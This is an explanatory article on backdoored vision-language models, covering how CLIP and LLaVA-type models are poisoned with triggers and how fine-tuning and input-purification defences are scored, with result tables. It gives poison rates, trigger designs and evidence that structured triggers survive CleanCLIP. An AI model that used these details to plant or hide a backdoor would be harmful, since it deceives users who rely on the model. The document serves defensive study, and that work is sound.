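# Removing backdoors from vision-language models by fine-tuning and input purification

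## What a backdoor in a vision-language model is and how a defence is scored

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some match pictures with captions, and others answer questions about a picture in writing. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the model. It appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, which might be a small square of noise in the corner of a photograph. The resulting output, called the target output, might be a wrong label, a false caption or a fixed phrase. The model performs much as its users expect on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing usually does not reveal the backdoor.

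The risk arises because most organisations download a public model instead of training their own, then adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, point out that companies often hand this work to third parties or use data from untrusted sources, and that the finished models are used in areas such as medical diagnosis and driving. The defender has a model that may contain a backdoor but does not know the trigger, and wants to remove or block the hidden behaviour without losing the model's useful abilities.

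### How the two kinds of model process an image

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of *N* matching pairs, scales every vector to length one, and adjusts both encoders so that each image vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. Writing *I* for image vectors and *T* for text vectors, the loss that training minimises is

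$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_j\cdot T_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_k\cdot T_j/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model picks out the caption in the batch that belongs to image *j*, and the second measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to caption *j*. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones.

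A CLIP-type model can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without any training on the classes in question. The user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a tench fish"), computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each caption vector, and takes the class with the highest score. The label depends on the picture only through the image vector, so an attacker who can move that vector controls the label.

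A generative vision-language model has a longer chain. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in most of the defence experiments, a CLIP image encoder produces features for 576 patches of the picture. An adapter, here a small two-layer network, converts those features into visual tokens, vectors of the kind that a language model takes as input. The language model then receives the visual tokens together with the user's question and writes the answer one token at a time, so that the probability of a whole answer *o* given image *x* and question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

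$$p(o_{1:K}\mid x,q)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(o_k\mid o_{<k},x,q)$$

Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, has an adapter with parts in more places. One module compresses the visual tokens before they enter the language model, and other layers feed visual information into the language model's intermediate layers.

The backdoor in a CLIP-type model appears to be largely in the image encoder. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) took a poisoned CLIP model, dropped the text encoder, and trained a new linear classifier on the image encoder with clean data. The trigger still produced the attacker's class on 89.81% of images.

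Generative models give an attacker more places to plant a backdoor, including the adapter and LoRA weights. LoRA weights are small matrices added to a large model so that developers can fine-tune it without altering its original parameters. An attack called BadVision alters only the image encoder, and Yang and colleagues measured a 96.88% success rate for it. They also planted backdoors by fine-tuning either the encoder and adapter together (324 million parameters) or all of LLaVA (7.06 billion), and both methods worked on every test image.

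Most experiments confine the attacker to the adapter or to LoRA weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* that this is because the encoder and language model are public, so a defender can compare them with the official files and spot any unauthorised change. This reasoning holds when the supplier claims to have trained only the adapter. If the supplier has openly fine-tuned the whole model, every weight differs from the public version, and the comparison can't distinguish tampering from legitimate training. The comparison also fails if the public model was itself poisoned.

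### One poisoned example, from training to activation

Suppose the attacker wants a CLIP model to label any picture containing a trigger as a banana. They paste the trigger, a 16 × 16 pixel patch of random noise, onto an ordinary training photograph, say of a dog. They change the caption to "a photo of a banana" and return the pair to the training data. They do the same with other randomly chosen pictures.

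During training, the loss brings the vectors of the patched dog, a patched kitchen and a patched train closer to the vector of the banana caption. These pictures have nothing in common except the patch, so the model lowers the loss on all of them at once by associating the patch with bananas. When the attacker later pastes the patch onto a new photograph of a bus, the image vector lands near that of the banana caption, and the model returns "banana". It still returns "bus" for the same photograph without the patch, at least as often as a clean model of that quality would.

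Bansal and colleagues measured this shift by comparing 500 photographs with triggered copies of themselves, this time using a faint overlay as the trigger. They defined distance as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. In a clean CLIP model, the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy was 0.4, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.80. In the poisoned model it was 1.62, a similarity of only 0.19, so the embeddings of the two images had little in common.

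An attacker needs to poison very few training pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.0025%), the patch worked on 95.26% of test images, and with 1,500 it worked on 99.94%. Those models were weak, with a zero-shot accuracy of about 19% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. But Bansal and colleagues also poisoned the much stronger public CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 carried the patch. The attack then succeeded on 94.6% of images, while accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. The attack can also work without false captions. In a "label-consistent" version, the attacker patches only pictures whose captions already mention a banana, so a human inspector has no mismatch to notice. This version still had a success rate of 83.58%.

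For a generative model, each training example has an image, a question and an answer. To poison an example, the attacker adds the trigger to the image and changes the answer, typically to "you have been hacked lol". Next-token training then teaches the model to begin that phrase when the trigger is present, and each word of the phrase makes the next more likely. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 examples and poisoned 10% of them by default, while Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their 3,000.

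These rates are far higher than CLIP's 0.0025%, but the number of poisoned examples is similar, from 75 to 1,500 in the CLIP experiments and mostly from 300 to 1,500 in the generative ones. Yang and colleagues chose their rates to make the attacks strong, and went as high as 30% where 10% did not produce a reliable backdoor. The rates therefore don't indicate how much poisoned data an attacker would need, or that generative models are harder to poison.

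### The six standard triggers

The same six attacks recur throughout the literature on generative models, and three of them are also common in tests on CLIP.

BadNet is the patch already described. Blended mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, so the trigger has no location that a defender could cut out. WaNet bends the picture slightly along a smooth deformation field instead of adding content, and the pattern of bending is the trigger. ISSBA uses a trained network to embed a short text string invisibly in the pixels. The network adapts the hidden signal to each picture, so a defender who recovered the trigger from one image could not simply subtract it from another.

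TrojVLM and VLOOD use a plain image patch, but their text output is new. The other four attacks replace the whole answer with the target phrase, while these two insert it into an otherwise normal answer. A triggered picture of a parked motorcycle therefore yields an accurate caption with the target phrase added. TrojVLM adds a training loss that preserves the caption's meaning. VLOOD adds two losses that keep the model's behaviour on clean images close to normal. VLOOD also shows that an attacker can plant the backdoor using images from outside the original training data.

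The names hide some differences in strength, as the settings show.

| Attack | Bansal and colleagues, on CLIP | Yang and colleagues, on generative models | Zhang and colleagues, on generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 16 × 16 noise patch, random position | 30 × 30 noise patch, upper left | 30-pixel patch, upper left |
| Blended | Random noise at 20% weight | Hello Kitty picture at 10% opacity | Hello Kitty picture at 20% |
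| WaNet | Grid size 224, strength 1 | Grid size 224, strength 1 | Grid size 224, strength 1 |
| ISSBA | – | Hidden string "Stega!!" | Hidden string "Stega!!" |
| TrojVLM | – | Patch; phrase at a random position in the caption | Patch; phrase inserted into the answer |
| VLOOD | – | Patch; phrase at a random position in the caption | Patch; phrase inserted into the answer |

Defences reported to stop "Blended" in different papers may have faced different attacks. A Blended trigger at 10% opacity is a different test from one at 20%, and both differ from a layer of random noise. Yang and colleagues also trained their version of VLOOD on images from the ordinary training set, so it lacks the out-of-distribution (OOD) data that the attack is named for. An attacker who knows the defence can also design a trigger to survive it, as was done with BadCLIP for CLIP-type models.

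### What the defender has to work with

Defences differ first of all in what they require the defender to possess. None of those below requires the trigger.

| What the defender holds | What this makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect weights alone | Pruning on the basis of weight statistics | CLP, which removes channels with unusually large weights |
| The weights and some trusted samples | Fine-tuning, or pruning guided by behaviour on clean data | CleanCLIP, with 100,000 image-text pairs |
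| The weights, the original public checkpoint and a few trusted samples | Comparing what fine-tuning changed with what it should have changed | OrthoPurify, with 64 samples |
| The poisoned training set | Finding the poisoned examples, then unlearning them or training without them | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
| Control of the running model, including its internal signals | Input purification inside the model | CleanSight, with 200 clean samples for calibration |
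| Query access only | Input purification on the image, before the model receives it | Blurring, rotating or reconstructing the picture |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A defender who has a clean public checkpoint can subtract its adapter from the suspect one. This leaves exactly the change that the untrusted fine-tuning made, and the backdoor must lie somewhere in that change. OrthoPurify, the method of Yang and colleagues, depends on this subtraction. The subtraction is impossible for a CLIP model that was poisoned during its original training, because no clean earlier checkpoint exists. When a clean checkpoint does exist and trusted data is plentiful, it is simpler to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the public one again. Repair makes most sense when the defender has too little data or computing power to do this.

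Using trusted samples assumes more than it appears to, because someone has to know that the samples are clean. Bansal and colleagues drew theirs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images. They state that they assume the copy they downloaded in January 2022 was clean, but note that others have shown that poisoning such web-scale collections is practical.

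Having the poisoned training set helps a defender less than one would hope, because the poisoned examples can be hard to identify. Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to CLIP by scoring every training pair with a clean CLIP model and treating the worst-matched pairs as poisoned. This caught 64.66% of the BadNet examples but only three of the 1,500 label-consistent examples, because the captions in the label-consistent examples match their pictures.

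Defenders who control only the running model, or only the images they send to it, cannot remove the backdoor from the weights, so their defence has to work again on every query. However, they need no training run. For someone who rents a model through a remote interface, changing the image before sending it may be the only option. CleanSight, the method of Zhang and colleagues, suits a defender who hosts the model, because it needs access to the language model's internals to monitor and alter the attention weights (the numbers that set how much each token draws on each other token).

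### Measuring whether a defence works

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the target output. The defender wants the ASR to be as close to zero as possible.

Papers count successful attacks differently. For CLIP, Bansal and colleagues add the trigger to ImageNet validation images and count how many the model assigns to the target class. They leave out images that already belong to that class, because a model that labels a patched banana "banana" may simply be correct. For generative models, Yang and colleagues search the output for the target phrase, ignoring capitalisation, on 512 images held out of training. This rule is easy to apply but strict. An answer that contained "you have been hacked" without the final "lol" would count as a failed attack, so a defence that merely garbled the phrase would get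 a perfect score.

A defence can also lower ASR by ruining the model, since a model that outputs nonsense never gives the target output. When Yang and colleagues applied a pruning method called ANP to LLaVA on visual questions, the ASR for ISSBA fell from 99.22% to 0.20%, but the score on clean questions fell from 66.41 to 17.97. Defences are therefore scored on a second measure, clean performance, which is the model's score on inputs without a trigger.

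For CLIP-type models, clean performance is classification accuracy. For visual questions, it is the V-score, which measures accuracy against answers collected from people, ten per question in the usual test set. For captions, it is CIDEr, which compares word sequences in the model's caption with those in captions people wrote. CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100. It also depends heavily on caption style. Qwen3-VL scores far below LLaVA before any defence, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its longer captions matching the short human references poorly. CIDEr scores are therefore mainly useful for comparisons within one model.

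The measured gain also depends on which model the defence is compared with. TrojVLM lowered LLaVA's CIDEr to 107.66, and OrthoPurify raised it to 130.08, about 22 points above the backdoored model. A LLaVA model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without poisoned data scored 125.23, so the gain over a clean model is only about 5 points. The rest of the increase reverses damage done by the attack.

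Zhang and colleagues add a third measure, poisoned utility, which is how good the model's answers to triggered inputs are once the defence has acted. A user whose photograph happens to carry a trigger wants a correct answer, and a defence can block the attacker's phrase without producing one. They say that defences that alter the pixels typically leave this score close to zero, so an attacker loses control of the answer but can still spoil it. Few papers report poisoned utility. A full assessment also includes false alarms and the resources needed to run the defence.

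Researchers can compute ASR because they planted the backdoor and have the trigger. A defender in the field does not have the trigger, so they can measure only clean performance while adjusting a defence. They must rely on published experiments for evidence that the defence lowers ASR, so the design of those experiments matters a great deal.

#### Why ASR needs a baseline

A clean model can also give the target output, so an ASR above zero does not show that a backdoor is present. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted small, recognisable pictures into larger ones and counted a success when the model's caption was close in meaning to the small picture's caption. A clean model succeeded on 43.33% of the images because it described the small picture it saw. When they replaced the recognisable pictures with faint noise or meaningless patches, the clean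 model's rate fell to between 0.67% and 2.00%. A defended model with an ASR of 43% on the recognisable trigger might therefore have no backdoor left.

The baseline is much lower when the target is an arbitrary phrase. Yang and colleagues found that a LLaVA model trained without poisoned data never produced "you have been hacked lol", and Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for the public CLIP model before they poisoned it. So nearly all of the remaining ASR in these tests comes from the backdoor.

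Interpreting a result between these extremes requires the baseline. After OrthoPurify, the BadVision attack still had an ASR of 6.84%, which Yang and colleagues describe as close to the clean false-alarm rate of 2.73%. On 512 images, those rates correspond to 35 successful attacks and 14 false alarms. If we treat the two counts as independent samples, chance alone would not usually produce a difference this large, so some of the backdoor probably survived, though very little compared with the original ASR of 96.88%.

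A backdoored model can also give the target output when no trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues investigated why certain defences had damaged clean performance so badly and found that the model was often producing the attacker's phrase on clean images. Target outputs on clean inputs are therefore worth counting too, both before and after a defence.

#### What zero successes in 512 tests means

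OrthoPurify's main result is an ASR of 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks, each measured on 512 images. The true rates could still be above zero, since each is estimated from a limited sample.

Suppose the attack still works on a fraction *p* of all images. The chance that 512 independent tests show no success is (1 − *p*)<sup>512</sup>. The highest value of *p* that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

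$$(1-p)^{512}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{512}\approx\frac{3}{512}\approx 0.6\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a success, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. An attacker who submitted 10,000 triggered images to a model at that limit would expect about 59 successes. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 triggered images without a single success. On 512 images, one success is 0.20%, so published ASRs of 0.20% and 0% differ by a single image.

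Pooling the 24 results would give a tighter limit on their average, but an attacker needs only one combination that works. The limit also accounts only for chance in the choice of test images. It may not hold if future images differ from the 512, or if the attacker changes the trigger, its strength or how it is planted.

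## Fine-tuning a poisoned CLIP model on clean image-text pairs

The simplest way to repair a suspect CLIP model is to continue training it on image-text pairs that the defender trusts. This sometimes weakens the link between the trigger and the target output, but in 2023 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the backdoor survived almost intact. Later methods therefore change what the model learns from the clean pairs.

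### Why clean pairs can leave the trigger in place

Clean fine-tuning uses the same contrastive loss as CLIP's original training. To see what it does to a single image, write *p*<sub>jk</sub> for the probability that the model assigns to caption *k* as the match for image *j*. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length one, the slope of the image-to-text part of the loss for that image is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial I_j}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\left(T_j-\sum_k p_{jk}\,T_k\right)$$

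Training moves the image vector against this slope, towards its own caption and away from the average of the captions to which the model currently assigns high probability. If the model already assigns the right caption a probability close to one, the term in brackets is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

The clean images do not contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning loss does not depend on whether the model places a photograph of a bus with the trigger patch near "bus" or near "banana". Fine-tuning can still move that photograph's vector, because all images share the same encoder weights, but only as a side effect of fitting the clean pairs.

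Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on 100,000 clean pairs. ASR fell from 99.94% to 99.8% for the BadNet patch and from 99.17% to 98.0% for WaNet. The largest drop, for the label-consistent attack, was from 83.58% to 70.12%. The distance between a photograph and its triggered copy also barely changed, from 1.62 to 1.58, according to Bansal and colleagues' slides on the same work. The clean pairs came from the collection on which the model had already trained for 64 epochs, so training on them again probably changed the weights little.

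Clean fine-tuning did much better in some of the tests in *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used OpenAI's public CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a standard convolutional network. The researchers planted each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned it on clean pairs from the same collection. The clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the WaNet attack from 91.83% to 0.57%, but left that of the BadNet attack at 62.14%.

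The way they planted the backdoor may explain part of the difference. They poisoned the model for 5 epochs with a peak learning rate (the setting that scales each weight update) of 0.000001. The repair lasted 10 epochs with half the batch size and 4.5 times the learning rate, so it made four times as many updates, and larger ones. Bansal and colleagues instead used a long poisoned training run and a gentle repair. Neither group varied this factor on its own, but a backdoor added briefly to a finished model is plausibly easier to remove than one learned during the model's original training.

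### How CleanCLIP works

CleanCLIP keeps the contrastive loss and adds two more comparisons, image with image and text with text. One training step runs as follows.

1. The defender draws a batch of *N* clean image-text pairs.
2. A program makes a distorted copy of every image with AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions such as shearing, rotation and colour changes. It makes an altered copy of every caption with EDA, which replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words.
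3. The encoders turn the originals and the copies into vectors.
4. The ordinary contrastive loss compares the original images with the original captions.
5. A further loss compares each image with the distorted images and each caption with the altered captions.
6. The optimiser updates both encoders to lower the weighted sum of the two losses.

With a tilde marking the copies, the added loss and the total are

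$$\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{I_j\cdot\tilde I_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_j\cdot\tilde I_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{T_j\cdot\tilde T_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{T_j\cdot\tilde T_k/\tau}}\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{CleanCLIP}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$$

Both weights were 1 in the main experiments. The image-image loss does not use captions. To lower it, the encoder has to place a photograph near its own distorted copy and far from the other photographs in the batch, which requires it to encode what the picture shows. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that learning about images independently of text would break a link that exists only between images and text.

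The table gives their results on the small CLIP models trained from scratch.

| Treatment | BadNet ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR | Label-consistent ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18.3–19.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Added loss alone | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| CleanCLIP (both losses) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18.1–19.0% |
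| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.17% | 40.4–41.4%, as a classifier |

When used alone, the added loss removes nearly all of the backdoor but also reduces the model's accuracy by about a third, because it no longer keeps images aligned with their captions. The contrastive loss preserves that alignment and, with it, some of the backdoor. CleanCLIP compromises by combining the two losses, which leaves an ASR of about 10% on three of the four attacks.

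CleanCLIP weakens the backdoor in the image encoder itself. When Bansal and colleagues repeated their linear-classifier test after CleanCLIP, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.73% instead of 89.81%, and accuracy stayed at 40%. The distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy fell to 0.57.

CleanCLIP also depends on training without the poisoned data. When Bansal and colleagues used the same combined loss during the original training, with the poisoned pairs still present, ASR stayed between 88% and 99% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet. The poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link between trigger and target that the added comparisons were meant to weaken.

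The amount of clean data matters most for patches, which were the hardest triggers to remove even though a human inspector would spot them most easily. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning, the BadNet patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.00% with 10,000 clean pairs, 50.32% with 50,000, and 10.46% with 100,000. For WaNet, 10,000 pairs were enough to reduce ASR to 0.16%.

The source of the clean pairs also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Fine-tuning on COCO, which contains photographs with human-written captions, left BadNet with a success rate of 29.31% and Blended with 0%. Fine-tuning on SBU Captions, which was collected from the web, left BadNet at 2.5% and Blended at 19.74%. Accuracy fell to about 15% with both datasets. Bansal and colleagues attribute this drop to the mismatch with the original training data, but they also used a learning rate 50 times higher than in their main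 experiments, which could account for some of it.

For the poisoned CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, fine-tuning with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs lowered the patch attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

### Supervised fine-tuning on a labelled task

A defender who needs only a classifier can instead fine-tune the poisoned image encoder on labelled images, as shown in the last row of the table. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 per class, using the ordinary classification loss. ASR fell to zero or almost zero for all four attacks.

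Fine-tuning removes the backdoor only if it changes the encoder's weights. The linear classifier mentioned above was also trained on clean labelled images, but its encoder was frozen, and the backdoor survived. Fine-tuning the whole encoder at a fairly high learning rate overwrites the features that responded to the trigger, along with many useful ones. With only 5,000 labelled images, ASR was still 0%, but accuracy was 12.7%, lower than the poisoned model's accuracy before any labelled training. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have lost much of what it had learned earlier.

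The accuracy of about 41% comes from a classifier trained on the test's own classes, so it cannot be compared with the 19% before treatment, which comes from zero-shot matching with captions. The procedure produces a classifier for a fixed list of classes, not a clean CLIP model that can match any picture with any caption.

### What CleanerCLIP adds

CleanCLIP's text comparison makes only small edits to captions, such as deleting a word or substituting a synonym, which usually leave the meaning intact. Xun and colleagues argue that this is too weak against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger so that the embeddings of triggered images fall among those of genuine images of the target. Their method, CleanerCLIP, adds captions whose meaning is deliberately wrong.

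In each epoch, the method picks a random subset of captions, 1,000 in most of the experiments. A parser breaks each caption into a subject, a relation and an object, which the method uses to make a short factual caption. For example, "a brown dog chases a red ball" could become "dog chases ball". The method then makes a counterfactual caption, such as "dog paints ball", by randomly choosing whether to replace the adjectives, the verb or the nouns. The replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms that Xun and colleagues assembled with WordNet, a lexical database, and ChatGPT. The method has to replace words of every kind because the defender does not know which concept the attacker chose.

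A further contrastive loss then trains the model to match each image with its factual caption, with the counterfactual captions added to the incorrect options. The total loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the full CleanCLIP loss. The aim is to make text vectors respond to small changes in meaning, so that the target caption's vector is no longer close to those of the triggered images.

Xun and colleagues compared the methods on the public ResNet-50 model. SIG, one of the attacks they added, overlays a faint wave pattern on the picture.

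| Attack | ASR with no defence | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.28% | 62.14% | 1.88% | 0.45% |
| Blended | 68.70% | 40.45% | 13.29% | 12.84% |
| SIG | 80.08% | 7.71% | 10.06% | 1.41% |
| WaNet | 91.83% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 0.15% |
| ISSBA | 50.08% | 3.82% | 3.87% | 1.06% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 96.22% | 69.87% | 17.85% |
| Clean accuracy | 58.5–59.6% | 52.7–55.7% | 52.2–55.0% | 51.3–54.9% |

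The counterfactual captions help most against BadCLIP. Against Blended they barely improve on CleanCLIP, and against the remaining attacks they reduce an already small attack success rate.

The table also shows that CleanCLIP's augmented comparisons did no better than plain clean fine-tuning against SIG, WaNet and ISSBA. They made a large difference against BadNet and Blended, whose standard triggers on CLIP are random noise, and a smaller one against BadCLIP. Xun and colleagues do not discuss this pattern.

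Most of CleanCLIP's accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning itself. In the BadNet test, clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 59.32% to 54.98%, and CleanCLIP lowered it to 52.62%. A model trained on 400 million varied pairs becomes less general when it is fine-tuned on a few hundred thousand pairs from one source.

Xun and colleagues also counted how often the target class appeared among the model's ten best guesses. With CleanerCLIP applied against the Blended attack, "banana" was the best guess on 12.84% of triggered images but was in the top ten on 46.72%. The second figure would be about 1% if the model ranked "banana" no higher than the other classes among the 1,000. The trigger therefore still raised the target's rank strongly, even when another class ranked first. This matters for applications such as image search, where a user sees several results.

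CleanerCLIP needs little extra training. For BadNet, altering 50 captions per epoch was enough to cut ASR sharply after one epoch. BadCLIP needed 2,000 to 3,000, so Xun and colleagues used 3,000 for that attack. A real defender does not know which attack they face and would have to use 3,000 every time. That seems acceptable, since going from 50 to 3,000 lowered accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.29%.

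### Structured triggers and the limits of augmentation

The standard tests on CLIP lean heavily on random noise, which an attacker has no obligation to use. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, replaced the noise with simple regular patterns and left the rest of each attack unchanged. These structured triggers were

- a 16 × 16 patch of coloured stripes, each one pixel wide;
- the same kind of stripes laid over the whole picture at 3% weight;
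- faint triangles laid over the picture at 15% weight;
- the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters.

The attacker needs no access to the model for any of these attacks. Singh and colleagues poisoned public CLIP models by fine-tuning them on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of which carried the trigger and a banana caption. They then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs that did not overlap with the poisoned set. They tested CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and with ViT-B/32, a transformer that reads the image as a grid of squares, each 32 × 32 pixels.

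| Trigger | ResNet-50, no defence | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, no defence | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2% | 14.5% | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4% | 19.5% | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 99.8% | 15.2% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 48.7% | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% | 42.4% | 99.8% | 62.9% |
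| Clean accuracy | 56.9–57.7% | 52.9–53.4% | 58.6–59.8% | 54.6–55.1% |

The two patches in the first rows are the same size and differ only in content, but on ResNet-50 the striped one survives fine-tuning more than four times as often. Accuracy drops by about four and a half points in both cases, so a defender without the trigger could not tell the successful repair from the failed one.

How badly CleanCLIP fails depends on the trigger, the architecture and the target. It reduced the ASR of the striped overlay to 15.2% on ViT-B/32 but left it at 61.8% on ResNet-50, while the ASR of the triangles was lower on ResNet-50. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 37.7% when the target was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". A single test with "banana" as the target therefore gives only a rough idea of how a defence will perform.

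CleanCLIP also failed to remove backdoors from newer and larger models. On ViT-L/14, a bigger CLIP model, the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was still 84.5% for the striped patch and 83.4% for the text overlay. On SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch, the rates were 56.8% and 87.6%.

Singh and colleagues also tested caption retrieval on COCO photographs, counting an attack as successful when the target caption appeared among the five best matches. The triangle overlay on ViT-B/32 succeeded on 99.9% of images before CleanCLIP and 98.5% after. Even when an attack fails, its trigger can make retrieval less accurate. After CleanCLIP on ResNet-50, WaNet succeeded on only 5.1% of images, but the model's best match was a correct caption for just 23.1% of the warped images, compared with 43.2% of the clean ones.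 Some of that gap may come from the warping itself, which makes a picture harder for any model to recognize.

#### Why the stripes survive

Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP works on triggers that resemble its augmentations. The image-image loss trains the encoder to give an image and its augmented copy similar vectors, and so to ignore whatever the augmentation changed. If the augmentations resemble the trigger, the encoder learns to ignore the trigger too.

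They tested this by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set of distortions. The ASR of the striped overlay on ResNet-50 fell from 61.8% to 0.1% with no loss of accuracy, but that of the text overlay fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. The encoder had learned to ignore stripes, and very little of this carried over to the text overlay, which is also a regular pattern. A defender who guesses the trigger correctly can therefore remove the backdoor, but an attacker can choose from an unlimited number of patterns.

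It is less clear why the random-noise trigger is so easy to remove. Singh and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the augmentations include random noise. But AutoAugment's standard operations change geometry and colour, and none adds random noise. Some do disturb fine pixel texture, which might have a similar effect on a trigger that consists only of such texture.

They also make a stronger claim, that CleanCLIP cleans a model only by damaging it and that its added loss contributes nothing. Their evidence comes from the striped patch, where giving the added loss far more weight hardly changed the ASR, but raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003 cut the ASR from 62.3% to 16.8% and accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. The claim is convincing for that trigger, but not in general. It conflicts with their own test of added stripes, where changing only the augmentations removed the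 backdoor, and with the results for noise triggers, where CleanCLIP far outperformed clean fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The added loss does remove backdoors if the augmentations happen to cover the trigger.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Neural Antidote*, that defences that fine-tune the entire model offer only marginal resistance to the newest attacks and often lower clean accuracy, particularly when clean data is scarce. One response is to stop relying on augmentations that resemble the trigger. Singh and colleagues do this with their method, PAR, which pushes the model's vectors away from their poisoned positions.

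### RoCLIP as a fine-tuning method

RoCLIP tries to prevent a backdoor from forming while a model trains on data that may be poisoned. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) explains that it matches an image with the most similar caption in a random pool instead of always using the image's original caption. RoCLIP would then usually pair a patched photograph of a dog with a caption about dogs instead of the false caption about a banana. It does this matching at regular intervals, with strongly distorted images, and uses ordinary contrastive training in between.

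Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP by starting from a pre-trained ResNet-50 CLIP model instead of random weights. They trained for 24 epochs on the poisoned set of 400,000 pairs, because RoCLIP is designed for poisoned data. The starting model appears to have been the public one, before any poisoning. If so, the experiment measured how well RoCLIP resists a backdoor during fine-tuning, rather than how well it removes an existing one.

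It resisted the noise overlay well, with an ASR of 1.5%, and the striped overlay almost as well, at 7.0%. The ASR was higher for the triangles (37.1%) and the text (59.1%), and highest for the noise patch (75.1%) and the striped patch (82.0%). Because the noise patch had such a high ASR, the results do not divide simply between noise and structured triggers. A small patch may leave the rest of the picture clear enough for the model to learn both the scene and the patch, but the experiment does not establish this.

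Accuracy fell by about ten points, to between 47.2% and 48.2%, roughly twice the loss from CleanCLIP. A higher learning rate lowered the striped patch's ASR to 45.0% and accuracy to 40.7%. Part of the loss may come from the distorted images. Singh and colleagues point out that flipping a picture makes a caption about left and right false, and that changing its colours can make a caption that mentions colour false. RoCLIP is more exposed to this problem because it matches distorted pictures with text. CleanCLIP compares a distorted picture only with its original, so it never trains on these false pairs.

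### How the original training affects the repair

CleanCLIP's effectiveness also depends on how the suspect model was pre-trained. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained poisoned models on sets of 3 million and 6 million image-text pairs using several training objectives, then applied CleanCLIP to each model. Objectives that produced higher zero-shot accuracy also tended to produce backdoors that were harder to remove. With the stronger objectives, CleanCLIP was ineffective even after extensive tuning of its settings.

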